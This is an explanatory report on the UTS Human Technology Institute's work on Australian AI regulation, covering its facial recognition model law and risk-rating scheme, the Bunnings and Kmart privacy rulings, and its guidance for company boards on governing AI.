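# The UTS Human Technology Institute's work on AI governance and regulation in Australia

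## The institute and the Australian law it works on

The Human Technology Institute is a research and policy centre at the University of Technology Sydney (UTS). It drafts proposals for Australian law on artificial intelligence, advises governments, and produces guidance and training for organisations that use AI. Its founders are Edward Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner of Australia, and Nicholas Davis, who previously worked at the World Economic Forum. The institute is known mainly for a 2022 outline of a facial recognition statute (the "model law"), a programme on how companies should govern AI, and its advice on a law for high-risk AI. AI is high-risk if its likely effects are serious enough to trigger extra legal duties.

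The institute began as a university training initiative. In July 2021 UTS announced that Santow would lead a new programme in responsible technology, and GovTech Review's *Ed Santow to lead UTS's responsible tech initiative* (2021) gave his starting date as 1 September. UTS planned leadership courses for senior people in government and business, and courses for sectors such as financial services. Santow was to work in the university's Centre for Social Justice and Inclusion. Its head, Verity Firth, argued in the UTS announcement (2021) that universities should be leading the discussion of technology and the public good.

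Ed Husic, then the federal Minister for Industry and Science, launched the institute on 18 October 2022 in front of 180 guests (UTS, 2022). The facial recognition report had come out in September. In November, the data scientist Sally Cripps joined as a third director from Data61, the digital research arm of the national science agency CSIRO. UTS also appointed her to a chair in mathematics and statistics (UTS, 2022).

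That leadership has stayed in place. The Human Technology Institute's *Our team* page lists Cripps as director for technology, Davis for strategy and operations and Santow for policy and governance, with Adam Berry as deputy director. Santow was still speaking as co-director in November 2025, when UTS (2025) published the institute's statement welcoming a planned Australian AI Safety Institute. The staff work through three "labs" for skills, practical tools and policy.

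Davis's earlier career partly explains the institute's interest in companies. He was Head of Society and Innovation at the World Economic Forum, according to Responsible Investment Association Australasia's *Professor Nicholas Davis*. At the launch, Santow (2022) praised Davis's ability to bring people from industry, government and civil society to agreement. Santow's previous post matters more, because much of the institute's policy work continues a project he ran there.

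### The Human Rights and Technology Project

The Australian Human Rights Commission is an independent statutory body and the country's national human rights institution. Santow was Human Rights Commissioner from 2016 to 2021 and spent three of those years on the Human Rights and Technology Project. The project drew on 291 written submissions, 725 consultation participants and 2,149 national survey respondents, according to Information Access Group's *Technology ethics and human rights*. The final report, dated 1 March 2021, made 38 recommendations. The Attorney-General tabled it in Parliament that May.

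*Human Rights and Technology Final Report* (Farthing, Howell and colleagues, 2021), which Santow co-wrote, covered both AI-assisted decisions by organisations and access to digital technology for people with disability. The institute took up the first subject. The Commission considered only decisions in which AI is a material factor and which have a "legal or similarly significant effect" on someone, a phrase from Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. A decision has a legal effect if it changes a person's legal status or rights, as when an agency grants or refuses a welfare payment. A similarly significant effect does not change legal rights but still greatly affects a person's opportunities, behaviour or wellbeing. The institute uses the same test in its proposals on facial recognition and high-risk AI.

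The Commission recommended a human rights impact assessment before any government agency uses AI to make administrative decisions, notice to the people affected, and independent review of the merits of each decision. It also wanted companies to notify the people affected, and it wanted a ban on companies' use of "black box" systems whose decisions nobody can explain. It proposed an AI Safety Commissioner, an independent statutory office that would advise government and business and build expertise among existing regulators. It also called for a moratorium on facial recognition and other biometric technology in high-risk decisions until Parliament passed stronger protections.

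The model law is an attempt to write down what those protections might be. Davis, Perry and Santow (2022), in *Facial Recognition Technology*, described moratoria like San Francisco's as useful against a specific risk but "a limited and blunt instrument", since they leave many other uses unregulated. Santow had called for a moratorium only eighteen months earlier. The two positions are compatible, because the Commission's moratorium was a stopgap, but the institute concentrated on permanent rules instead.

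Several people made the same move as Santow, including Sophie Farthing, the Commission report's first-named author, and Lauren Perry, who was on the Commission's staff. Both were in the first team that Santow introduced at the launch. UTS had been one of the project's four major partners, and Firth had served on its expert reference group. The institute therefore started with a worked-out position and people who already shared it. This helped it work quickly and consistently, but its later reports are weak as independent confirmation of the Commission's findings.

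### Money, partners and independence

UTS funded the facial recognition report. The report also acknowledges a Microsoft donation to a wider university programme, Technology for Social Good, but doesn't give the amount. Davis said in an online session published by UTS (2023) that the Minderoo Foundation, a philanthropic body, supports the three-year corporate governance programme. The accounting and consulting firm KPMG Australia, the law firm Gilbert + Tobin and the software company Atlassian are "advisory partners", which the university says contribute resources and expertise. At the launch, UTS also named Microsoft, LexisNexis Pacific, Transport for NSW and Minderoo as project partners.

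Some of these organisations have a stake in the rules the institute proposes. Microsoft, for example, makes facial recognition software. When Davis and colleagues listed the events that had most influenced their approach, they included Microsoft's refusal to let police use its products and its later decision to restrict who could buy them. The institute also advised Atlassian, a partner, on a template for companies to review their own use of AI. Atlassian released the template in 2023, and UTS (2023) quoted Davis calling it a great example of partners "pushing the frontiers".

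Eleven outside experts advised on the facial recognition report, but the institute did not ask them to endorse it, and Davis, Perry and Santow described themselves as its sole authors. This makes clear who is responsible for the text, but not whether the partners influenced the choice of topics or the general preference for regulated use over outright bans.

The model law's content offers some reassurance about the institute's independence, because it would put legal duties on every company that develops facial recognition for the Australian market, including Microsoft, and would prohibit high-risk uses with few exceptions. But large technology companies had been complaining that existing law was inadequate, and a company that has already withdrawn a product loses little when the law makes its competitors do the same. Support for regulation is therefore poor evidence for or against independence.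 The better safeguard is that the institute names its supporters and publishes its reasoning, so that others can check it.

### Seats on government bodies

The institute also advises government through Santow, whom Husic appointed to a temporary Artificial Intelligence Expert Group in February 2024. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *New artificial intelligence expert group* (2024), the group had twelve members and first met on 2 February. Its task was to help the department develop options for "mandatory guardrails", legal duties for those who build and use AI in high-risk settings. The group was due to end on 30 June 2024, according to Copyright Agency's *Government announces temporary AI reference group* (2024), but the institute still described Santow as a member that October.

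By then the government had published its guardrails proposal and asked for comment. *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia* (Farthing, Perry and colleagues, 2024) was the institute's response. Santow co-wrote it, so he was commenting publicly on a policy he was also advising on in private. The submission discloses his membership in its opening pages, in the same passage that describes the institute's advice to governments as independent.

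In New South Wales, Santow has sat on the state government's AI Review Committee. He and Myfanwy Wallwork, a fellow of the Human Technology Institute, were members of the expert advisory group for a project that the James Martin Institute for Public Policy (JMI) ran with the state's Chief Data Scientist, Ian Oppermann, from June to December 2023. The project team held more than 20 consultations and set out 15 policy options. These included making the state's AI Assurance Framework part of its purchasing rules, giving regulators more resources, and creating an Emerging Technology Commissioner, similar to the AI Safety Commissioner proposed in 2021.

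The resemblance is unsurprising. Wallwork and another member of the group, Peter Leonard, had served on the Commission's expert reference group. Oppermann held a chair at UTS, and the university was a founding partner of JMI, which the state government set up in 2021, according to India Education Diary's *UTS welcomes Peter Shergold as new Chair of JMI*. Australian AI policy draws on a small circle of specialists, so several reports from that circle making the same recommendation are weaker evidence than the same number of independent reports would be.

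### Rights and privacy in Australian law

The institute builds its proposals on human rights, a less obvious choice in Australia than in Europe. Australia has joined seven core United Nations human rights treaties but has no national human rights act or bill of rights. Victoria, Queensland and the Australian Capital Territory have their own human rights acts, which apply mainly to bodies performing government functions there. The federal Human Rights (Parliamentary Scrutiny) Act 2011 defines the recognised rights, which officials must consider when they draft legislation, but it does not give people a general right to sue a company or an agency for a breach.

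Farthing and colleagues argued in the 2024 submission that the 2011 list could nonetheless supply a legal definition of "harm" for an AI statute. Courts and other authorities have spent decades interpreting the rights on it, whereas "risk of harm" by itself has no settled meaning. Treaties bind states, but companies own much of the AI in question. For companies, Farthing and colleagues cite the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which describe what businesses should do. Those principles are not binding law, so a statute would have to turn them into duties.

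Australia has no general rights law, so it relies mostly on the Privacy Act 1988. The Act's Australian Privacy Principles govern how federal agencies and many private organisations collect, use and disclose personal information. Biometric data used to verify or identify people counts as "sensitive information", and an organisation generally needs a person's consent to collect it.

The Act has wide gaps. According to Davis and colleagues, in 2022 it exempted small businesses, media organisations and political parties altogether. It also allowed law enforcement bodies such as the Australian Federal Police to collect sensitive information without consent if the collection was "reasonably necessary for" or "directly related to" their work. Davis and colleagues considered this a broad exception. It would cover most police uses of a face database, because most of those uses relate directly to policing.

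The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), the federal privacy regulator, enforces the Act. Its Commissioner can open an investigation without waiting for a complaint, decide whether an organisation has broken the law, and order it to stop. In 2021 the Commissioner made two such decisions about a face-matching tool that Clearview AI, an American company, had built by copying more than three billion images of people from websites. The Commissioner found that Clearview had collected the images without consent. The Commissioner also found that the Federal Police, which had used the tool, had failed to carry out a privacy impact assessment, a study of a project's effects on privacy that agencies must complete before significant new uses of personal information. The Commissioner noted that errors in face matching affect some groups more than others, including people of colour,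 but had no power to rule on discrimination.

### Technology-neutral law and presumptions

The Privacy Act does not mention facial recognition. Like most Australian law, it is technology-neutral, meaning that it governs conduct whatever tool people use. The Racial Discrimination Act 1975, for instance, applies whether a guard or a camera system turns a customer away. A technology-neutral law does not go out of date with each new product, but it can leave people unsure how an old rule applies to new technology. Davis and colleagues thought it only "arguable" that a face-matching system with more errors for one racial group would breach discrimination law, and in 2022 they knew of no significant Australian case outside privacy law.

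Technology-specific law applies to a named technology. South Australia has had such a law since December 2020. It requires venues with 30 or more gaming machines to use an approved facial recognition system to spot people who are barred or who have excluded themselves because of problem gambling. The model law and a statute for high-risk AI would also be technology-specific. The drawback is that similar tools can fall outside the definition. Davis and colleagues acknowledged this when they urged lawmakers to adapt their principles to systems that recognise people by voice, gait, iris or body odour. In its 2024 submission, the institute took no position on the right balance between the two kinds of law.

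Both proposals also use a rebuttable presumption, a legal starting point that stands unless someone shows good reason to depart from it. Farthing and colleagues wanted the high-risk AI statute to presume that whoever is responsible for making a decision with AI is legally liable for the decision's effects. If a bank refused a loan because of a score from software it bought, the customer might otherwise have to work out whether the bank or the software company was at fault. Under the presumption, the bank would be liable unless it could show why it should not be. The model law uses a presumption to link a system's overall risk rating to its single worst feature.

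### The proportionality test

A right such as privacy is not absolute, so a system that intrudes on it may still be lawful. International human rights law uses a proportionality test to decide whether it is. Davis and colleagues illustrated the steps below with a school that wants to mark the roll by scanning students' faces.

1. Identify the rights at stake. Face scanning collects sensitive information about every student, so it restricts their privacy.
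2. Ask whether any of those rights is absolute. Nothing can justify torture, for example, and a measure that restricted an absolute right would fail here. Privacy can give way to other interests, so the school may go on.
3. Ask whether the restriction serves a legitimate aim. The school needs to know where its students are at the start of each class, partly for their safety. That is a legitimate aim.
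4. Ask whether the restriction is reasonable, necessary and proportionate to the aim. This means looking for other ways to achieve it that intrude less.

The fourth step is a problem for the school because a teacher can achieve the same aim by calling out names, without collecting anyone's biometric data. Davis and colleagues concluded that the scheme "could fail", depending on the circumstances.

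Their caution is fair, because the test does not specify how good the alternative has to be. A roll call takes time, and a student can answer for an absent friend. A school that had repeatedly lost track of children despite careful roll calls would have a stronger case than one that wanted to save five minutes. Supporters of the test see this flexibility as its merit, because it takes account of safety, cost and commerce as well as rights, and requires whoever wants the technology to explain why something simpler would not work. But two honest assessors can reach different answers, and without a federal human rights act Australia has few court decisions to guide them. Under the model law, the first assessor would usually be the school, which would have to declare that it had considered whether the restriction was justified.

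## Judging a facial recognition system under the 2022 model law

The model law sets out a procedure for applying the proportionality test to one technology. Davis and colleagues define facial recognition technology as any computer system that uses data from human faces to verify who someone is, identify them or infer things about them. Anyone who develops or deploys such a system in Australia would have to rate its risk to human rights, publish the rating and follow the rules for that level of risk. Foreign companies that market their systems in Australia would have the same duties. The model law is an outline and leaves some details open.

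The three functions of facial recognition carry different risks. Verification compares a face with one stored record to check a claimed identity, as when a phone unlocks or an airport gate compares a traveller with a passport photo. Identification searches a database for a match to an unknown face. Analysis infers other things about a person, such as age, health, mood or intentions. Davis and colleagues trust analysis least, because its accuracy is "at best, unproven". The model law doesn't cover software that only detects that a face is present, such as a camera's autofocus.

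### The five risk factors

The assessor rates the system on five factors. Each rating describes the risk to people's rights as moderate, significant or extreme. The outline sets likely minimum ratings for most factors.

| Factor | Moderate | Significant | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Homes, cars, workplaces, schools, online spaces | Stadiums, pubs, theatres | Streets, parks, libraries, shops |
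| Function | Verification | Identification | Analysis |
| Performance | No set minimum; the rating rises with errors and weak security | | |
| Role in decisions | No set minimum if the system does not contribute to a significant decision | Contributes to a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect | No set minimum, but automation raises the rating |
| Consent | Everyone affected can freely agree or refuse | Some people cannot | A large proportion have little or no ability to do so |

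Performance has no fixed scale because products differ so much. Davis and colleagues cite tests of 293 identification algorithms by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in which the share of searches that missed a person who was in the database ranged from a few tenths of one per cent to more than 50 per cent. With poor images, the error rates of good algorithms rise to over 20 per cent. The assessor therefore has to consider the actual cameras, staff and lighting, and whether errors fall more heavily on some groups. Even an error rate of one per cent would produce about 10,000 mistakes in a week if a system scanned the million or so people who pass through Sydney Airport in that time.

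For the fourth factor, the assessor asks whether the system's output contributes materially to a decision, whether that decision has a legal or similarly significant effect, and how far it is automated. A department store that turns someone away because of a false match may not breach a legal right of entry, but Davis and colleagues think the effect would probably count as similarly significant.

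The highest of the five ratings then sets the system's presumptive risk level. If every rating is moderate, the system is base-level risk. One significant rating makes it elevated risk, and one extreme rating makes it high risk, even if the other four are moderate. This stops a company from offsetting a serious problem with good ratings elsewhere, though the particular circumstances or the company's safeguards can justify a lower level. The rule is less useful for problems that add up, because a system with five significant ratings gets the same presumptive level as a system with one.

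### A supermarket and a bank

Davis and colleagues use a supermarket and a bank to illustrate consent, but their criteria can also be used to rate both on the other factors. Suppose a supermarket scans every customer to look for known shoplifters and puts up signs at the entrance.

- **Place:** extreme, because anyone can walk into a supermarket.
- **Function:** significant, because the system compares each face with a watchlist.
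- **Performance:** uncertain until the supermarket tests the system in its own stores. Security cameras often catch moving faces at bad angles, so laboratory results would be a poor guide.
- **Role in decisions:** at least significant if staff eject people because of a match.
- **Consent:** significant, because some customers will miss the signs or have no real choice. In a town with one grocery shop, an assessor could reasonably choose extreme.

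The supermarket's system is presumptively high risk, and the model law would prohibit it unless an exception applied. The location determines this rating, as the same system at a stadium would probably be elevated risk.

Suppose a bank lets customers log in to its mobile app with their face instead of a password. The place is virtual and the function is verification, so both ratings are moderate. Consent is also moderate, because anyone can keep using a password. The performance rating depends on which error is more likely. A customer whom the app fails to recognise can type a password, but a false match could let a stranger into the account. The fourth factor, whether the system's output leads to a material decision, is also debatable. Davis and colleagues say that unlocking a personal device does not usually involve such a decision, but a bank login controls access to money. If the assessor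 treats the login as a convenience and the system tests well, the overall level is base-level. If the bank abolished passwords, some customers could no longer refuse freely, and the level would rise to elevated.

### The impact assessment and the duties

The company records its reasoning in a Facial Recognition Impact Assessment. In the first step, it declares how it will use the system, whom the system will affect, how the five factors apply and what the overall risk level is. It also declares that it has considered whether any limit on human rights is justified and that it reasonably believes the system is lawful. In the second step, it sets out the specific risks, the system's technical limits, the results of testing across demographic groups, the measures it has taken and any conditions of use.

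The regulator, probably the OAIC, would publish the assessments in a searchable online register. An entry would not mean that the regulator had approved the system. The company would have to update its assessment if a change to the system's design, purpose or context affected any of the five factors.

Some deployers of base-level systems could rely on the developer's assessment. The bank, for example, could register that it was using a product within the developer's stated conditions. A private individual who used such a product non-commercially would not need to register anything.

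Each higher level of risk adds duties. At the base level, a company would have to follow the Privacy Act without its usual exemptions, tell people about the system and let them refuse before it is used on them. It would also have to meet a new technical standard covering matters such as security, audit logs and testing. People who refuse should be able to access the same goods, services or venues on substantially similar terms, unless facial recognition is the only practical way to decide who gets access.

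For an elevated-risk system, the deployer would need its own full assessment, trained staff and human review of significant decisions. It would also owe a duty of care to the people affected, who could take legal action over a breach of that duty. A regulator or court could demand a report on the system's performance, its security breaches and any departures from normal procedure.

The consent duty is a serious obstacle for shop security, whatever the risk level, because known shoplifters will refuse a scan if they can. Davis and colleagues allow exceptions to consent only in "a rare set of circumstances", and give police and security work as their example. They do not make clear whether the regulator could excuse a shop from the duty.

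### The ban on high-risk systems and its exceptions

The model law prohibits high-risk systems, with three exceptions. One allows the regulator to authorise a system if the applicant shows that it can manage the risks to human rights appropriately. Davis and colleagues suggest this for uses such as a phone app that helps blind people recognise emotions, which would otherwise be high risk because it analyses faces. Another exception covers academic research that has ethics approval and is supervised by a regulated body such as a public university, as long as the system does not produce decisions with legal or similarly significant effects.

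The third exception is a special regime for police and national security agencies. The regulator would have to approve an agency's impact assessment before the agency used any facial recognition system. High-risk uses would be limited to serious crimes, identifying the dead and some missing persons cases. Davis and colleagues suggest counting a crime as serious if it carries a minimum prison sentence of three years, but warn that sentences are an imperfect guide. Agencies could not use the technology to find whistleblowers or journalists' sources.

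A match could not be the sole basis for identifying someone in a criminal investigation or trial. The agency would have to tell the court and the people affected that it had used facial recognition. A second officer, generally more senior, would have to review any match from a database search before officers acted on it.

Live or routine scanning of people who are not suspects would need a "face warrant" from a judge or similar independent authority, with a time limit and a specific purpose. "Routine" includes workarounds, such as sending officers to photograph everyone at a protest and immediately running the photos through a database. Councils and private owners could not connect public CCTV to facial recognition to build a live surveillance network.

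The *Bridges* case in the United Kingdom shows why an outside decision-maker matters. South Wales Police used a system that compared live camera images with a watchlist. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner who was not on the list, challenged it after he passed the cameras in Cardiff in December 2017 and at a protest in March 2018. The Court of Appeal of England and Wales ruled in 2020 that the police had no lawful authority to use the system, because individual officers had too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to put the cameras. The police had also never checked whether the software had an unacceptable bias by race or sex.

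A face warrant would take the decision to scan a crowd away from the police, and the model law's testing rules deal with bias. But the outline limits who may go on a watchlist only indirectly, through the serious-crime threshold.

In the Clearview AI case, the Commissioner acted only after the Australian Federal Police had started using the tool, and ordered them to stop. Under the model law, the regulator would have had to approve the use first.

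### Weak points in the design

The model law's main weakness is that a company rates its own risk, and that rating determines its duties. The company also makes the initial decision on whether the presumption applies. The supermarket could declare that its small watchlist and quick deletion of images reduce the risk from high to elevated, register the assessment and start scanning. It would need permission only if it rated the risk as high.

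The regulator could audit the assessment and substitute its own rating. Affected people, or a group supporting them, could complain, and companies that failed to complete or register an assessment would face civil penalties. These checks would mostly operate after scanning had started. The public register is valuable because people could at least use it to see which companies to scrutinise. In 2022, it took a consumer group, CHOICE, to expose facial recognition at Kmart, Bunnings and The Good Guys, as its article *Kmart’s facial recognition technology broke the law, commissioner rules* recounts. However, a company that never registered could go unnoticed in the same way.

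The regulator's workload is a related problem. Davis and colleagues expected many assessments and thought checking every one would be unreasonably costly. The regulator would also approve police systems, decide applications for high-risk uses, hear complaints and help to write the technical standard. Davis and colleagues wanted the regulator to have more funding and to recover the cost of authorisations from applicants, but did not estimate how much it would need. According to CHOICE, the OAIC's investigation of Kmart alone took three years.

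On paper, the presumption bans most uses in public places, because streets, shops and public transport all start at extreme risk. This seems right for a camera that scans everyone who walks past, but too strict for a shopper who chooses to pay by face at the till, where the function is verification and consent is easy to obtain. The company could try to rebut the presumption, but the outline does not specify how much evidence it would need. The regulator's early decisions would therefore determine how wide the ban was in practice.

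### The arguments for a ban and for wider use

Some critics think no procedure can make facial recognition acceptable in public. Tom Sulston of the advocacy group Digital Rights Watch told Information Age (*Bunnings to scan shoppers' faces across Australia*, 2026) that it has "very few" responsible uses and none in public places. He called it unreliable and "fundamentally racist", and warned that employers could use it on their own staff. John Pane of Electronic Frontiers Australia objected that it treats every customer as a suspect.

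Davis and colleagues reply that a complete ban would also stop beneficial uses. Blind people use facial recognition to tell who is near them, and police in New Delhi said it had helped them identify almost 3,000 missing children in four days. This is a good answer to a complete ban, but Sulston objects mainly to the technology's use in public places, which the model law also prohibits by default, so the disagreement is over the exceptions. Existing moratoria also have exceptions. Vermont lets police use the technology in some child sexual abuse investigations, and San Francisco's Board of Supervisors can approve uses by city departments.

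A better argument for a moratorium is that it would protect people while Parliament works out the details of the legislation, although someone would still have to enact or order the moratorium. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Guardrails for High-risk AI*, a summary of its submission on the government's 2024 proposals, gives the model law "in-principle support" and repeats the Commission's 2021 call for a moratorium until specific legislation is in place.

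The Human Rights Law Centre, a legal advocacy organisation, also welcomed the model law and urged the Attorney-General to use it as a starting point. Both endorsements came from organisations close to the project. The centre's *Australia needs dedicated facial recognition technology law* discloses that its senior lawyer Kieran Pender had served on the project's expert group, and Santow had led the Commission's earlier work on the subject.

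Retailers want more freedom to use the technology, mainly to protect staff. In *Retailers welcome WA’s facial recognition tech trail*, Kelly (2026) reported the Australian Retail Council's figure of about 800,000 retail crime incidents in 2024, one in five involving threats, aggression or similar behaviour. The council says 10 per cent of offenders cause about 60 per cent of incidents, which is the best argument for a watchlist. It also commissioned polling in which 81 per cent of respondents supported using the technology to identify people who had threatened staff with a weapon, a narrower question than whether shops should scan everyone to find them.

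There is less evidence that the technology reduces violence. Bunnings (2026) reported that 69 per cent of staff in its New Zealand stores thought facial recognition had improved safety, based on a survey with 150 respondents that the hardware chain had commissioned. Wesfarmers, Kmart's owner, told iTnews that threatening incidents over refunds rose 85 per cent between August 2024 and March 2025, compared with 28 per cent for other threatening incidents (*Kmart Australia's use of facial recognition breached privacy*). But Kmart had stopped using the system in 2022, so a rise that began two years later is weak evidence that the system had been preventing such incidents.

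Under the model law, retailers can apply to the regulator for authorisation, but they cannot use the police exception, even to catch thieves. A shop with a serious violence problem could make a case, but it would have to do so before scanning anyone.

### Bunnings and Kmart

The Bunnings case tested similar questions under the existing Privacy Act. Bunnings scanned customers in 62 stores between November 2018 and November 2021 and compared their faces with a list of people it considered a risk. In November 2024 the Privacy Commissioner, Carly Kind, found that this breached the Act. Bunnings went to the Administrative Review Tribunal, which can review and replace a regulator's decision.

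On 4 February 2026, the tribunal partly reversed her decision, according to *Bunnings "wins" appeal on Facial Recognition Technology* (Klimt, Brown and Suzuki, 2026). It held that Bunnings did not need consent, because the Act's exceptions covered its limited purpose of fighting serious retail crime and protecting people in its stores. According to the OAIC, the tribunal upheld the findings that Bunnings had not properly notified customers and should have completed a formal, documented risk assessment. It also agreed that even a momentary scan counts as collecting personal information.

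The tribunal gave weight to repeat offenders, the size and layout of the stores, and products such as axes and drills that people can use as weapons. Kind did not appeal. In the OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner statement on Administrative Review Tribunal's Bunnings decision*, she called the ruling "a useful case study, rather than a green light" for other retailers.

The tribunal considered whether the system was suitable, whether less intrusive alternatives existed and whether the intrusion was proportionate. An assessor under the model law would ask much the same questions, so a regulator might well have authorised Bunnings' system. The main difference is that the model law would have required authorisation before the first scan, unless Bunnings had successfully argued for a lower risk level. Bunnings instead decided for itself in 2018 and got a ruling more than seven years later.

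Kmart had a weaker case. It used facial recognition in 28 stores between 2020 and 2022 to detect refund fraud, scanning everyone who entered and everyone at the returns desk, according to Bright Law's *Privacy and facial recognition technology*. In August 2025 Kind found that this was neither necessary nor proportionate. SBS News' *Unlawful* reported that she considered the value of the fraudulent returns, Kmart's profits, the system's "limited effectiveness" and the effect on customers' privacy. Kmart has taken the decision to the tribunal, which will hold hearings in early 2027.

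That date comes from the OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner publishes updated guidance on facial recognition in retail spaces*, which revised the regulator's advice on consent after the Bunnings ruling. The OAIC still tells retailers to assess each use separately. It also reported that 45 per cent of Australians considered facial recognition one of the biggest privacy risks in 2026, up from 27 per cent in 2023.

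### Use without a dedicated law

No Australian government has enacted the model law. Australia had no legislation dedicated to facial recognition in September 2026, according to the Hawkesbury Gazette's *Is your supermarket scanning your face?* (2026), although narrow rules exist, such as South Australia's for gaming venues.

Companies are going ahead with facial recognition under the Privacy Act. In December 2026 Bunnings announced that it would introduce the technology in South Australia from February 2027, in Victoria from mid-2027 and in other states and territories later. It says it will delete within two seconds the images and face data of people who do not match its watchlist. The OAIC told Information Age that it had no role in approving the plan. Coles and Woolworths, the two largest supermarket chains, have also tested facial recognition. Coles said that its test used no customer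 or staff data, and Woolworths ran its test at a support office in New Zealand. The Hawkesbury Gazette reported that neither has announced a rollout in Australian stores.

Police use is also growing. McConvey (2026) reports in *Western Australia privacy commissioner not consulted on police facial recognition trial* that the state's police began a live trial in June 2026, using cameras on a marked van, without consulting the commissioner. The model law would require a regulator's approval and a face warrant for such a trial. A federal statute might not be enough, because each state generally regulates its own police. Davis and colleagues therefore wanted the states either to pass matching laws or to give the federal Parliament power to legislate nationally.

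## Governing AI inside a company

The tribunal accepted much of Bunnings' case but found that the company should have completed a formal, documented risk assessment. The institute's AI Corporate Governance Program deals with who in a company approves an AI system, what they check first and what they write down. The institute's *Essential Components of AI Governance* (2024) defines AI governance as the system by which an organisation manages its development and use of AI.

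Davis explained the focus on companies in a launch webinar, the Human Technology Institute's *Recording* (2023). He estimated that the private sector does about 90 per cent of major AI research and supplies more than 95 per cent of the applications people encounter in daily life. He also thought many company leaders knew too little about their own organisations' AI and the laws that already covered it.

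### What company leaders reported in 2023

Lauren Solomon and Davis published the programme's first major report, *The State of AI Governance in Australia*, on 31 May 2023. Between December 2022 and April 2023, the institute ran surveys, structured interviews and workshops with more than 300 company directors and executives, according to its *Advancing AI Corporate Governance in Australia*. Almost two-thirds of organisations were using AI or actively planning to. The most common uses were customer service, marketing and sales, clerical work, human resources and product development. Three of those five directly affect customers, employees or job applicants.

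Companies' governance of AI lagged behind their use of it. Davis told the Human Technology Institute webinar that companies talked a lot about AI risk but had done very little to change their behaviour. A year later he gave rough numbers at a webinar for the Australian Institute of Company Directors (AICD), a membership body for board members and senior leaders. About a third of organisations reported no AI governance and another third relied on their existing arrangements, according to AICD's *AI governance for directors*. Very few had set up anything specifically for AI. Relying on existing arrangements is not always a failing, since an ordinary privacy review can catch misuse of customer data whether or not AI is involved.

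These figures come from leaders describing their own organisations, and leaders don't always know what their staff are doing. When Davis looked at employees' daily work, he could not find an organisation without AI. About half of the people he spoke to who used generative AI at work had not told their bosses. The two-thirds figure therefore probably understates use, even though it includes companies that were only planning to start. Answers about governance may overstate it, because an executive can truthfully report a policy that staff don't follow.

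The total of 300 also covers all three methods, so the percentages are probably based on fewer answers. Davis said the leaders the project engaged ran organisations that used or planned to use AI. Interviews can show how these organisations make decisions, but not how common AI is in Australian business.

Executives who were new to AI mostly rated its risks as low to moderate. Those with more experience gave more ratings at both extremes. Davis thought this was good news for risk-based regulation, because it suggested that companies could tell a mapping program from a system that makes decisions about people. He acknowledged that some of the low ratings might reflect complacency. If so, a law that relied on companies' own ratings, as the model law does, would miss some dangerous systems.

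### Harms and existing duties

Solomon and Davis distinguish harm, which happens to a person or group and is often irreversible, from risk, which companies usually take to mean a possible future loss to the organisation. For example, the federal government's automated Robodebt scheme raised unlawful debts against welfare recipients. An agency could list such a scheme in its risk register as a legal and reputational problem without mentioning those recipients.

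The report traces harms to three sources. An AI system can fail, for example by making more errors about one group of people than another. Someone can use a system to mislead. Davis's example was the hotel comparison site Trivago, whose algorithm left consumers worse off. Or a company can use a system that works well but isn't needed, such as cameras that read every number plate in a shop's car park and match it to a store card. Davis said in 2023 that the law did not really cover unnecessary use. If the tribunal upholds the Kmart decision, privacy law covers some of it, at least for biometric data.

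Companies suffer from these failures too. An American helpline announced in 2023 that a chatbot called Tessa would replace its staff, then withdrew the chatbot within about ten days because its answers put people at risk. Davis used the case to show how a poor service can bring regulatory trouble and bad publicity.

Under the Corporations Act 2001, directors have personal duties to act with care and diligence (section 180) and in good faith for a proper purpose (section 181). Davis found that many non-executive directors, who sit on the board but do not manage the company, had not thought of these duties as covering AI. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the companies regulator, has since said that the duties "extend to the adoption, deployment and use of AI", according to AICD's *A Director's Guide to AI Governance* (2026).

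Other laws bind the company itself. The Privacy Act applies when it uses personal information to train, test or run an AI system, and from 10 December 2026 its privacy policy must disclose certain automated decisions that use such information. Consumer law prohibits misleading claims, including exaggerated ones about what a product's AI can do. Discrimination law applies if a system disadvantages people because of their race, sex, age or disability, and it covers both direct and indirect discrimination. Work health and safety law requires employers to protect workers as far as is reasonably practicable, and New South Wales has added a duty about digital systems that allocate work. A company still has these duties when it buys the software from someone else, though Davis said executives and directors often did not realise this.

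### The recommended steps and a hiring tool

Solomon and Davis recommended that companies acquire expertise, adopt an AI strategy, build a governance system and develop a human-centred culture. In June 2024, the institute and the AICD turned this research into a set of guides for directors, including a checklist for small businesses and charities (Human Technology Institute, 2024). They updated the guidance in June 2026 because companies depended more on AI and the technology had changed quickly (AICD, *A Director's Guide to AI Governance Version 2*, 2026).

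Expertise comes first because directors cannot question a briefing they do not understand, though they needn't be technical specialists. The 2026 guide suggests that a board without the necessary knowledge could take training, recruit a director who has that knowledge or set up an advisory committee.

The board sets the strategy by deciding what the company wants from AI and how much risk it will accept. It may set stricter limits for customer-facing systems than for those that only staff use.

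The governance system puts those limits into practice. The company makes a senior executive accountable for AI, keeps a register of its AI systems, tests them and reports problems to the board. AICD's *Concise snapshot*, which summarises the first guide, also told boards to confirm that someone was monitoring high-risk and mission-critical systems.

A human-centred culture depends on training, and on consulting the people whom a system will affect.

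Suppose a company with 800 employees wants to buy software that ranks job applicants. It could apply the guide's advice like this:

| Who | What they decide | What they record |
|---|---|---|
| Board | Whether AI may influence hiring, and which risks are unacceptable | A statement of risk appetite |
| Head of human resources | What problem the tool should solve, and whether something simpler would do | The business case and recruiters' comments |
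| Accountable executive, perhaps with an AI committee | Whether to buy the tool, and on what conditions | Privacy and impact assessments, bias tests and an entry in the AI register |
| Legal and purchasing staff | The contract terms | The supplier's duty to report incidents and the company's right to run tests |
| Recruiters | Whom to interview | Their reasons for following or overriding the ranking |

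Before signing, the company should find out how the supplier tested the tool, who owns and hosts it, and what the fallback is if it stops working. Trying the tool on past applications would also be sensible, because the supplier may have tested it on a very different group of people.

Failure could be hard to see. Suppose 600 men and 400 women apply in the first six months, and the tool recommends 120 of the men (20 per cent) and 40 of the women (10 per cent) for interview. The executive should suspend the ranking until someone finds the cause of the gap, even though it may reflect differences in relevant qualifications rather than unlawful discrimination.

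Recruiters should also read a random sample of rejected applications without seeing the tool's scores. Otherwise they will meet only the candidates it favoured, and a tool that rejects good applicants will seem to work well. The AICD guide lists bias testing and human review among its common controls, but the company has to decide how large a gap is too large.

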